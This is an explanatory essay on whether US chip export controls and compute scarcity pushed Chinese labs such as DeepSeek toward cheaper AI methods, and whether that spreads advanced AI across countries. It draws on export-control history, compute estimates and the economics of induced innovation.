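# Does a shortage of computing power make AI more efficient, and does that spread advanced AI across countries?

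## What is the claim, and what must be true for it to hold?

Developers build and run artificial intelligence (AI) models on specialised chips, and since October 2022 the United States has barred companies from selling the most powerful of these chips to China. A common argument is that the ban, by leaving Chinese laboratories short of chips, unintentionally pushed them to find cheaper ways to build AI, and that these methods now make advanced AI affordable for more countries. The argument became prominent in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

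R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Writing out these steps helps most with mathematics and programming. DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 on 20 January as "on par with OpenAI-o1", the reasoning model the US company OpenAI had released a few months earlier. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school pupils, according to Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Anyone could download the model or talk to it for free. Within a week DeepSeek's app had topped Apple's download chart, as Aspan reported in *US stock markets tumble as investors worry about DeepSeek* (2025).

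On Monday 27 January 2025, shares in Nvidia, the US company that designs most of the world's AI chips, fell by 16.9% and the Nasdaq index fell by 3.1%, according to Choe (2025), in *Tech stocks tank as Chinese AI competitor makes its debut*. *DeepSeek shakes up stocks as traders fear for U.S. tech leadership* (Fortune, 2025) put Nvidia's loss at roughly $600 billion. No US company had ever lost so much market value in a day. The Fortune article reported that investors sold because a cheap model running on less advanced chips cast doubt on the high valuations of companies like Nvidia. The share price later recovered, and on 6 October 2026 Nvidia was close to a market value of $6 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026).

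Most of the savings came from V3, a general language model of December 2024, and not from R1, the later model that DeepSeek built on it and that investors reacted to. V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million by DeepSeek's own account. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, who heads DeepSeek's US competitor Anthropic, called V3 the real innovation and R1 much less interesting as engineering. It is also unclear how weak DeepSeek's chips were. The company trained V3 on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made to comply with the 2022 US export controls. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim point out in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) that the H800 matched the H100's performance (Nvidia had mainly slowed the connections between chips) and that Washington did not ban it until October 2023. DeepSeek also operated a cluster of 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, acquired before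 the controls.

### The basic terms

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. V3 has 671 billion parameters. Training sets these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly while the computer works through a huge body of text. Inference is running the finished model for users. DeepSeek ran V3's main stage of training once, in less than two months, but every question users ask requires a little more inference.

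Providers usually charge for inference by the token. According to VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*, when R1 was released, OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1 and DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1. The companies' underlying costs may be closer together than these prices, since RAND noted that some analysts suspected DeepSeek's margins were thin.

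Compute is the computing power used for training or inference. One measure is chip-hours. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours of H800 time, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Another measure is the number of FLOP, which are single operations, such as additions or multiplications, on decimal numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). A single H100 chip performs around 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and would need more than 300 years to perform that many, so developers link thousands of chips together.

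AI chips are processors that carry out very many of these operations at once. In *AI American Dream*, the Hudson Institute, a US think tank that wants America to keep its lead, rates Nvidia's leading chips in 2026 as five to eight times more powerful than the best from Huawei, the main Chinese maker.

R1 is an open-weight model, meaning DeepSeek published its parameters for others to download and run. The licence lets people modify the model and sell products made with it. OpenAI did not publish o1's parameters, so customers could use o1 only through products from OpenAI and its partners.

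Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Between 2012 and 2022, better methods cut the compute needed for 93% accuracy on a standard image-recognition test by half about every nine months. The dollar cost also fell, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, but that drop combines better methods with cheaper chips. Pilz and colleagues separate these two effects with a pair of functions. An investment of *i* dollars buys *b* = *f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*) operations, where *f*<sub>h</sub> represents the price performance of the hardware. Those operations produce a model of performance *p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*b*), where *f*<sub>a</sub> represents algorithmic efficiency. Export controls shrink *b* or make it more expensive. The argument about DeepSeek is that engineers with a small *b* work harder to improve *f*<sub>a</sub>.

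### Three links

Avisha Mathur, an engineering student, put the whole argument into one sentence in The Wire, an Indian news site, in 2026: "The policy designed to kneecap China may have handed the world cheaper AI." That sentence joins three separate statements:

1. A shortage of compute leads developers to more efficient methods.
2. More efficient methods lower the cost of a given capability.
3. Lower cost spreads that capability across countries.

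The claim that a shortage of chips makes AI more efficient holds only if the shortage led developers to methods they would have found later, or not at all, with plentiful chips. DeepSeek had fewer chips than its largest American rivals and used them efficiently, but its engineers may have been skilled enough to find the same methods just as soon with twice the hardware. People who have looked closely at DeepSeek disagree on whether the shortage led to its methods or sped up their discovery.

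Even if a shortage of computing power leads to new methods, they might do little to lower the cost of AI in general, because a workaround for one obstacle mainly helps developers who face the same obstacle. For example, DeepSeek's team wrote software that keeps H800 chips calculating while data travels over the slow connections between them. A developer with faster connections has less waiting time to recover. The savings can also depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from experiments on small models and concluded that most of the efficiency gains they could account for up to 2023 grow with the amount of compute used, so a method that saves a great deal in a giant training run can save very little in a modest one.

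Costs can also fall without advanced AI spreading to other countries. A developer who finds a cheaper method may keep it secret. Pilz and colleagues observe that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. DeepSeek published both its weights and an account of its methods, but a shortage of chips does not by itself oblige a developer to do so. Other countries also need computers to run a published model, and almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Language can also be a barrier. Guo and colleagues warn that R1, which they optimised for Chinese and English, may reason and reply in English when users write in another language.

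AI could also become cheaper and spread for reasons unrelated to the shortage. If methods improve steadily everywhere, a country with few chips will eventually be able to build what only the richest laboratories could build before. That spread would not be evidence that restricting chips had caused it.

The second and third statements are about a fixed level of capability, such as that of o1 at the beginning of 2025, which may not remain "advanced". A model that only equalled o1 would be far from the frontier in December 2026. A country can therefore gain access to more capable AI every year without getting any closer to the frontier.

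### Four meanings of access

The third statement also depends on what people in a country want to do with a model. There are at least four possibilities, and they differ greatly in the chips, money and skill they require.

The least demanding option is to use a model through a service. Using R1 this way required an internet connection and either the free app or a few dollars per million tokens. The provider does all the computing on its own machines, sets the price, decides which requests to refuse, and can withdraw the service from a customer or a whole country.

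Running a model oneself removes that dependence, but it takes hardware. At one byte each, R1's 671 billion parameters fill 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on eight H100s. Smaller versions need much less. *Next-Level DeepSeek-R1* reports that one of them, derived from a later update of R1, runs on a single chip with 40 gigabytes of memory. That version is far smaller than the model that matched o1. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them whatever DeepSeek decides later, but has no right to its next model.

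A developer can adapt a model by training its published weights further on their own data, for instance to improve its answers in a language that the original handles badly. This requires suitable data and people with the right skills, but much less compute than training from scratch. For example, DeepSeek adapted six smaller existing models by training them on R1's outputs, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek reported that the two largest performed on a par with o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model. R1's licence allows anyone else to do the same.

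Training a comparable model is harder than using one. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for V3's final run, and the published cost excludes earlier research and trial runs. Amodei cites reports, which he could not confirm, that the company had some 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. A country that can train such a model no longer depends on what foreign companies choose to release. Cheaper AI might therefore let nearly every country use a good model through a service but almost none build one, and people call both the use of such models and the ability to build them the spread of advanced AI.

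### The main positions

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after the fall in Nvidia's shares, was an early statement of the view that "scarcity fosters innovation." It argues that companies with enormous amounts of compute feel less pressure to use it well, whereas DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not reach the top by adding more chips, so they worked on new ways of training. It adds that the controls may therefore be speeding up Chinese progress, and that once China can make leading chips of its own, it will have both plenty of compute and efficient methods. The commentary makes part of its case conditional on the accuracy of DeepSeek's cost figures. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) also holds that outside constraints pushed DeepSeek towards kinds of innovation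 that richer competitors had neglected. It leaves open whether this will widen participation in AI or leave it concentrated.

Lin and Heim replied to this line of thought in the RAND commentary, a week after the Brookings piece. They argue that efficiency gains are a normal part of AI development. By their account, better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given performance roughly every eight months over twelve years, a 262,000-fold reduction in total, and American companies constantly make their models more efficient too. They grant that scarcity may encourage efficient methods, but argue that it also limits how many experiments a laboratory can run, and most experiments fail. If having less compute produced better innovation, they say, poorly equipped start-ups should lead the field. They add that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named the embargo on high-end chips as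 the company's main constraint.

Pilz and colleagues, including Lennart Heim, focus more on who gains from efficiency than on where it comes from. They describe an access effect, in which a given capability costs less over time, so more people can use it. They also describe a performance effect, in which a given budget buys a better model. The performance effect benefits the largest spenders as much as anyone, so they tend to reach each new capability first, even while older capabilities spread.

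Amodei, who works in the industry and had called for stronger export controls some weeks before R1 appeared, gives a similar account. Suppose that a $10 million model can solve 40% of important coding tasks and a $100 million model can solve 60%. An innovation that doubles efficiency cuts those costs to $5 million and $50 million. He says companies then spend the full amount, or more, on a smarter model instead of keeping the savings, because a smarter model is worth so much to them. He also denies that export controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations.

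Gundlach and colleagues extend the point. In the model of Pilz and colleagues, everyone starts with equal access to an improvement in efficiency. If the size of the improvement depends on how much compute a developer has, a laboratory with few chips gains less from the same discovery than one with many.

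## Who is short of compute, and why has greater efficiency not ended the shortage?

The argument about DeepSeek starts from a shortage of compute, which Pilz and Khan (2026) quantify in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*. They convert each company's chips into B300-equivalents, the number of B300s (Nvidia's flagship chip) with the same total processing speed. The five largest US developers have access to an average of about 1.37 million B300-equivalents each, while the five largest Chinese developers average about 130,000, roughly a tenth as many. Both figures are estimates because companies seldom disclose what they own or rent.

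Chinese developers vary widely in how much compute they have. Seed, the AI division of TikTok's parent company ByteDance, has about 350,000 B300-equivalents, more than half of the top five's combined total. DeepSeek has about 35,000, a tenth of Seed's supply and about a fortieth of the average for a large US developer. The same US export controls apply to ByteDance and DeepSeek, so the controls alone cannot explain why DeepSeek has so little.

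Chinese developers rent about a third of the compute available to them from data centres abroad. Pilz and Khan therefore also compare the US and China by where the chips' users are based, regardless of where the chips are. By that measure, the US leads 8.1 to 1.

The ratio depends on the method of counting. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. This understates the gap in computing power because it counts weak and strong chips equally.

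| What is compared | US lead over China |
|---|---|
| Number of AI chips, end of 2025 (CSIS) | about 3 to 1 |
| Memory bandwidth (Pilz and Khan) | about 6 to 1 |
| Processing speed, by users' home country (Pilz and Khan) | 8.1 to 1 |
| Processing speed, average of the five largest developers (Pilz and Khan) | about 10.5 to 1 |

Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read data from its memory, matters most in inference. To produce each new token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and it often spends more time waiting for them than calculating with them. In training, the chip processes a lot of text at once and uses each parameter many times after fetching it, so processing speed matters more.

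For several years, China's leading chips were strong in memory bandwidth but weak in processing power. The clearest case is the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. A B300 has more than 24 times the processing power of an H20, according to the Institute for Progress (2025), a US think tank. The institute's *The H20 Problem* describes orders from three Chinese companies for over 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion. Those chips match about 54,000 B300s in processing power but about 650,000 in bandwidth, because an H20 reads from memory half as fast as a B300 (4 terabytes per second against 8). Serving users depends more on bandwidth and training depends more on processing power, so China is less far behind in serving users than in training new models.

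### Four years of chip controls

The US Commerce Department first restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia has redesigned its products several times in response, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes. The first rule covered the A100 and H100, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips. In October 2023 the department began to judge chips by their total processing performance and their performance relative to size, so the rules covered both new models. Nvidia then introduced the H20, which has fewer processing cores but fast memory. In December 2024 the department also restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need, making it harder for Huawei and other Chinese companies to build competitive chips.

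Chinese engineers thus had to contend first with slow connections and then with slow processing, and a workaround for one would do little for the other.

US export policy then changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that would have capped how much computing power most countries could import. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It stopped sales of the H20 that spring, then allowed them again in the summer in return for 15% of the proceeds. In December 2025 President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) dates the implementing rule to 15 January 2026. CNAS (2026), another US think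 tank, calculated that the new policy could allow China to import as many as 2.3 million H200s, with about twice the computing power of the chips it expected Chinese factories to produce that year.

Far fewer chips arrived. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August 2026, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Each company had US permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October and was no longer shipping any. She gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

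The Chinese government is responsible for some of the country's shortage. It approves imports of Nvidia's H200 chips case by case, and Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes it as trying to do without US chips to become self-reliant. Chinese factories cannot yet make enough chips to replace them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Even then, the total computing power of Huawei's output would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to about 2% in 2027, because Nvidia is making more and better chips.

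Renting chips abroad was the main legal way round the export controls, which covered shipping a chip but not using one over the internet. In August 2026 a US agency began to map these rentals. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, linked the review to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had drawn attention to the loophole. On 16 November the Commerce Department filed a rule to close it. BIS (2026), the department's export-control bureau, said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

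According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule now requires anyone who exports or passes on advanced chips to have a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or any other country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or little more than a third of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3. Data centres that operate as a single network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting the chips between buildings.

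The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The third of Chinese compute that is rented abroad is therefore at risk but has not yet disappeared. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-owned buyers. According to the rule, as quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

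Smuggling makes all these figures less certain. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. One of the largest US data centres draws about one gigawatt. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and foreign rentals, together with an end to H200 licences, would give the US 12 times as much compute as China in 2027, rather than 6 times. By 2030 the US could have anywhere from 5 to 17 times as much, depending mostly on how many chips China can make itself.

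### What the shortage looks like in China

In November 2026 DeepSeek began to ration its free service. Users reported daily caps and a new limit on input length, and DeepSeek cut off long conversations, according to *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026). Cutting off long conversations saves memory and bandwidth, because the model has to take account of all the earlier text each time it generates a token. The hundredth reply therefore uses far more of both than the first.

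DeepSeek is known for serving its models cheaply, but it still ran short of compute. An efficient model attracts users, and a company that cannot buy more chips must eventually turn some of those users away.

At the same time, many Chinese data centres have had unused chips. In March 2025, the MIT Technology Review article *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom. Now many stand unused* cited Chinese media reports that up to 80% of newly built capacity was idle. Local governments and companies with little experience of AI had rushed to build these centres. They had often bought weaker chips, or too few of any one kind to link into a large cluster, and built far from the cities where customers need quick replies.

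Compute is not interchangeable. A developer who needs several thousand fast, closely connected chips for a training run cannot use chips scattered over twenty sites instead, even if their total processing speed is the same. Software written for Nvidia chips also needs rewriting before it runs well on Huawei's. National totals that count every chip can therefore make China look better supplied than its leading laboratories are.

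Money is the other constraint, and people disagree on how much it matters. DeepSeek's founder blames the chip embargo and has said, "Money has never been the problem for us." But Chinese companies spend much less than American ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) notes that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025. If Washington lifted every control, Alibaba could afford more chips than it has now, but far fewer than Microsoft. For a company like DeepSeek, with its own funds and a small staff, the bans probably matter more than money.

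### Shortages outside China

US laboratories also ration compute. In March 2025 OpenAI added an image generator to ChatGPT, and demand was so high that its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced temporary limits while the company worked to make the feature more efficient. Anthropic introduced weekly limits for paying subscribers that August, partly because a few of them were running its programming tool around the clock. Both companies had far more chips than DeepSeek. OpenAI's response counts against the idea that scarcity gives Chinese engineers a special reason to economise, since a rich laboratory short of chips for a few weeks also tried to use them more efficiently.

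When OpenAI runs short of chips, it can order more and prioritize among uses for the ones it has until they arrive, but a Chinese laboratory may be unable to buy more legally at any price.

Waiting times depend partly on the supply of memory. Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, make nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory. They also make much of the ordinary memory in phones and computers, and they have moved production towards AI, where profits are higher. An Android Authority article of December 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, cites the market researcher IDC as saying that supply agreements and AI orders now take up about half of the available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 than in 2025, so people who never use AI are also paying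 for the shortage. New memory factories take years to build, so the industry cannot increase supply quickly even when buyers will pay very high prices.

Universities have a different problem: suppliers would sell to them, but they can't afford enough chips. Princeton University bought 300 H100s for AI research in 2024, which was a large cluster by academic standards but about a seventh of the number of chips that DeepSeek used for V3's final training run. Most university groups have far fewer, so they study small models or adapt ones that companies have published.

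Most countries have almost no AI chips. Since most advanced clusters are in the United States, China and a few rich countries, a researcher in Kenya or Bolivia generally has to rent compute from a foreign company. The November 2026 rule has little direct effect on such countries. The five countries that now need licences are more exposed. Two of them, Malaysia and Brazil, had been building data centres partly for foreign customers, and local companies there must now compete for chips with US-owned companies that do not need a licence.

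A more efficient method would affect these groups differently. A university with 300 chips could attempt experiments that previously required more chips than it had. A country with no chips would benefit only if the method made foreign services cheaper or allowed a good model to run on ordinary computers.

### Why savings lead to more use

The shortage of compute might persist even if better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given result, because greater efficiency can increase total use. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this effect in Britain's coal use in 1865. More efficient steam engines needed less coal for the same work, which made steam power cheap enough for many new purposes, and the country's coal consumption rose. Economists call this kind of response a rebound effect.

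Suppose a company uses one million tokens a day at $10 per million, and a new method cuts the price to $1. At that price, it is worth having a model check every document and answer every customer, so the company's use rises to 30 million tokens a day. Its spending triples, from $10 to $30 a day. If the price fell only because each token needs a tenth of the compute, the company's compute use has also tripled (30 × 1/10 = 3).

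If use had risen only fivefold, spending and compute would both have halved. In general, if the price falls by a factor of *k* and use rises by a factor of *m*, spending changes by a factor of *m*/*k*. Economists relate *m* to *k* through the price elasticity of demand, ε, where *m* = *k*<sup>ε</sup>. Spending rises when ε is greater than 1, and in the example ε is about 1.5.

For some tasks ε must be small. A company that wants one summary of each meeting will not order thirty just because summaries have become cheaper. But AI is unusual in that a model can often give a better answer by using more tokens. Reasoning models such as R1 can use thousands of tokens for one reply, and AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, may use millions. Few people would have paid for this at 2023 token prices. Inference prices have since fallen very quickly, which made these uses affordable,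 and they then took up much of the compute that had been saved.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has argued that developers respond in a similar way, so that algorithmic progress raises spending on compute. With a better method, each extra chip improves the model more than it did before. If customers will pay for the improvement, the chip also earns more, which gives the developer a reason to buy it. Amodei's example of the company that spends its savings on a smarter model rests on the same reasoning. The finding by Gundlach and colleagues that many methods save most at large scale would strengthen the effect, because a developer has to spend more to get the full benefit.

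The argument's weak point is its assumption that a better model will continue to be worth much more than a slightly worse one. If customers decided that the models they had were good enough, developers could use better methods to cut costs rather than to build better models, and spending would fall. Investors who sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 were in effect betting on this.

So far, spending on computing power has risen even as AI has become more efficient. In 2012 researchers trained AlexNet, the image-recognition model that set off the current AI boom, on two graphics chips. Despite the efficiency gains Lin and Heim calculated for the following years, US companies went on to fill data centres with hundreds of thousands of chips. The period since R1's release is a more direct test. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together invested about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's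 Hardware. By April 2026 they planned to spend $650 billion that year, Brookings reported, and the plans Fortune listed in October added up to as much as $740 billion. Not all of this money goes to AI, but AI accounts for most of the increase.

Chip sales are also still growing, though more slowly than in 2023. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. The slowdown could mean that buyers need fewer additional chips because methods have improved. But the rising price of memory suggests that manufacturers cannot keep up with orders, in which case chip sales reflect manufacturing capacity rather than demand.

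These figures are strong evidence against the prediction that efficient models would shrink the market for chips, but weaker evidence that efficiency caused the growth. Models also became much more capable between 2024 and 2026, and companies would probably have bought more chips for that reason even if the cost of running a given model had stayed the same. Separating the two causes would require knowing how much AI people would have used at the old prices, which nobody can observe.

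A rebound also works differently for a developer who cannot buy more chips. When OpenAI learns to serve twice as many users per chip, it can use the extra income to expand its data centres. With the same improvement, DeepSeek can serve twice as many users on its existing chips, but once demand has doubled it is short of compute again. It must then find another efficiency gain, charge more or turn users away.

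## Why might a shortage lead to better methods, and when would it hold research back?

DeepSeek has an obvious reason to want more efficient methods, but its engineers may not find any. Since the 1930s, economists have studied whether people respond to a scarce input by inventing ways to use less of it. Often they do, but scarcity can also discourage invention. AI researchers also need compute to test new methods, so a shortage can give them more reason to look for savings but make those savings harder to find.

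### Expensive inputs and the inventions that save them

The British economist John Hicks set out the idea that scarcity can prompt invention in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). In the chapter *Distribution and Economic Progress*, he asked why so many inventions save labour and so few save capital. He thought the main reason was price. For several centuries capital in Europe had grown faster than the supply of labour, which made labour relatively expensive, and he argued that a change in relative prices is "itself a spur to invention". He also suggested that people might notice labour-saving machines more because they cause more social conflict.

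Hicks described three ways an economy can use less of an expensive input. Production can shift towards goods that need little of it, firms can adopt known methods that were not profitable before, and inventors can look for new methods. An AI company that runs short of chips has similar options. It can offer customers a smaller model, adopt a published technique it had not used, or develop a new one. Each option lowers its costs, but only a new technique adds to what the rest of the world can do.

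Hicks called inventions that result from a change in prices "induced" and all others "autonomous". Many induced inventions are profitable only at the new prices. Others would have been profitable even at the old prices, if anyone had known of them. Hicks thought these were "perhaps not very common" but had little doubt that they occurred.

DeepSeek's software for working around the slow connections between H800 chips is useful only to developers with similar chips. Developers in California with faster chips would also have had reason to look for a method that halves the compute needed for any training run.

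### When scarcity encourages invention

Economic historians have often used Hicks's idea. In 1962 H. J. Habakkuk argued that American industry mechanised faster than British industry in the nineteenth century because American workers were scarce and expensive. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, points out that scarcity can also discourage innovation. With fewer workers, fewer people can use a new machine, and high wages leave firms with less profit to spend on it. In many standard models of economic growth, scarce labour slows technological progress.

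His analysis shows when each effect wins. Let *L* be the amount of the scarce input, θ the level of technology and *C*(θ) the cost of reaching that level. With the other inputs held constant, output is *G*(*L*, θ). Inventors choose the θ that makes *G*(*L*, θ) − *C*(θ) as large as possible, so they stop where a further improvement would cost as much as it adds. A small change in *L* then moves their choice by

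dθ/d*L* = *G*<sub>Lθ</sub> / (*C*<sub>θθ</sub> − *G*<sub>θθ</sub>).

The denominator is positive at the best choice, so the direction of the effect depends on *G*<sub>Lθ</sub>. This term measures how better technology changes the marginal product of the scarce input, which is the output one more unit would add. If better technology replaces workers, one more worker adds less than before, so *G*<sub>Lθ</sub> is negative and a fall in *L* raises θ. If it instead makes each worker more useful, *G*<sub>Lθ</sub> is positive and scarcity holds technology back.

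In one of Acemoglu's examples, θ represents a technology that moves tasks from workers to machines, and the best choice is θ = 1 − *L*<sup>1/3</sup>, where *L* is employment. If employment falls from 1/64 to 1/125, θ rises from 0.75 to 0.80. Technology has improved, but total output may still fall because fewer people are working. A shortage can therefore improve technology and still leave the people who experience it worse off.

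For AI, the condition is about how a more efficient method changes the value of an extra chip. Suppose a method doubles the work each chip can do. It is then worth as much to a company as doubling its chips, which would mean adding the equivalent of about 1.37 million B300s for the average large US developer and about 35,000 for DeepSeek. If the method costs both companies the same to develop, DeepSeek has more to gain only if an extra chip is worth over 39 times as much to DeepSeek as to the US company.

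That could happen if a developer had a fixed job to do, such as serving a certain number of users. Chips would be very valuable until the developer had enough for the job, and any more would be worth nothing. It is less likely if a developer can keep turning extra compute into better models that customers will pay for. Which case applies depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε. If ε is 1.5, as in the earlier example of the company that buys more tokens when they get cheaper, an extra chip is worth only about 11.5 times as much to DeepSeek (39<sup>1/1.5</sup>), and the American company has the stronger incentive. DeepSeek's incentive is stronger only when ε is below 1. So if demand for AI is elastic enough to produce a rebound in chip use, a shortage reduces the commercial reward for efficiency.

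This reasoning assumes that both companies have already made every saving worth the effort. People who believe scarcity helps often disagree, arguing that well-supplied laboratories overlook easy savings because nobody there has to look for them. If they are right, a shortage could lead engineers to methods that would have been profitable even before the shortage, which is Hicks's less common kind of induced invention.

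### Cotton and energy

The American Civil War provides one of the best historical tests of how inventors respond when the supply of an input suddenly changes. In 1860 Britain's cotton industry, the country's largest manufacturing sector, bought 77% of its raw cotton from the United States and 17% from India. From 1861 the Union navy blockaded the Southern ports. British output fell by as much as half, and mills turned to Indian cotton, which was dirtier and harder to prepare for spinning. Hanlon (2015) studied how inventors responded to the blockade in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*.

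Hanlon compared patents for three types of machine that dealt with the problems of Indian cotton (gins, which remove the seeds, and machines that open and clean the fibres) with patents for other spinning technology. Patents for the three types rose sharply. Simple improvements appeared in the first year of the war and more advanced machines followed, peaking in the third year. One large manufacturer, Dobson & Barlow, went through four gin designs in four years. He estimates that the waste from processing Indian cotton fell by 19 to 30% between 1862 and 1868.

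Prices also suggest that the new machines mattered. When Indian cotton became plentiful relative to American cotton, its relative price first fell, as expected. It recovered from late 1862 and stayed at or above its pre-war level until 1874, although Indian cotton was still relatively plentiful. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but their relative prices stayed low. Too little of either reached Britain to justify designing new machines for it.

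The test is unusually free of other influences, because British inventors did not cause the war and the British government hardly intervened in the market. The inventors mostly worked on the input they could still get, which the proverb in the title leaves out. Hanlon tests a theory, also developed by Acemoglu, that explains why. Scarcity raises the price of goods made with an input, which makes inventions for that input more profitable, but it also shrinks the market for machines that use it. When users can easily replace one input with another (an elasticity of substitution above 1), market size matters more than price, and inventors turn to the plentiful input. An earlier estimate of this elasticity for American and Indian cotton was 1.96.

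By analogy, a shortage of Nvidia's best chips might lead Chinese engineers to get more out of Huawei's chips or Nvidia's weaker ones, rather than to find methods that need fewer operations on any chip. The cotton evidence also concerns the direction of invention, and does not show that the industry as a whole advanced faster than it would have with American cotton.

Energy is a closer match to compute, since nearly every process uses it and engineers can use it more or less efficiently. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, studied US patents from 1970 to 1994, a period that included the two oil crises. He used citations between patents to measure how useful existing knowledge was to later inventors. Both higher energy prices and more useful existing knowledge led to more energy-saving inventions. If the same holds for AI, a shortage of chips should produce more new methods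 in China, which has many AI researchers, than in a country with few.

### Compute as a research tool

AI researchers test a new training method by training models with it, which uses the computing power the method is meant to save. A Victorian engineer, by contrast, could test a new cotton gin on a little cotton. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not produce a released model. They cite similar proportions for Chinese companies.

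Economists describe a process with several inputs by means of a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one for AI research:

*F* = [γ*K*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − γ)*L*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

*F* is the amount of effective research, *K* is the compute available for it, *L* is the researchers' labour and γ sets the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. Hicks introduced this concept in the chapter on invention. Compute and researchers are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. If they are complements, more of one is of limited use without more of the other. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*<sup>γ</sup>*L*<sup>1−γ</sup>.

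Suppose γ is one half, and a well-supplied laboratory uses one unit of compute and one unit of labour to produce one unit of research. A second laboratory has the same amount of labour but a tenth of the compute, roughly the ratio between the leading Chinese and American developers.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research with a tenth of the compute | Researchers needed to make up the loss |
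|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 2.8 times as many |
| 1 | 0.32 | 10 times as many |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | No number is enough |

With σ = 0.5, the formula for the second laboratory is *F* = 1/(5 + 0.5/*L*). Even an unlimited number of researchers could not raise *F* above 0.2, because they would be waiting for experiments.

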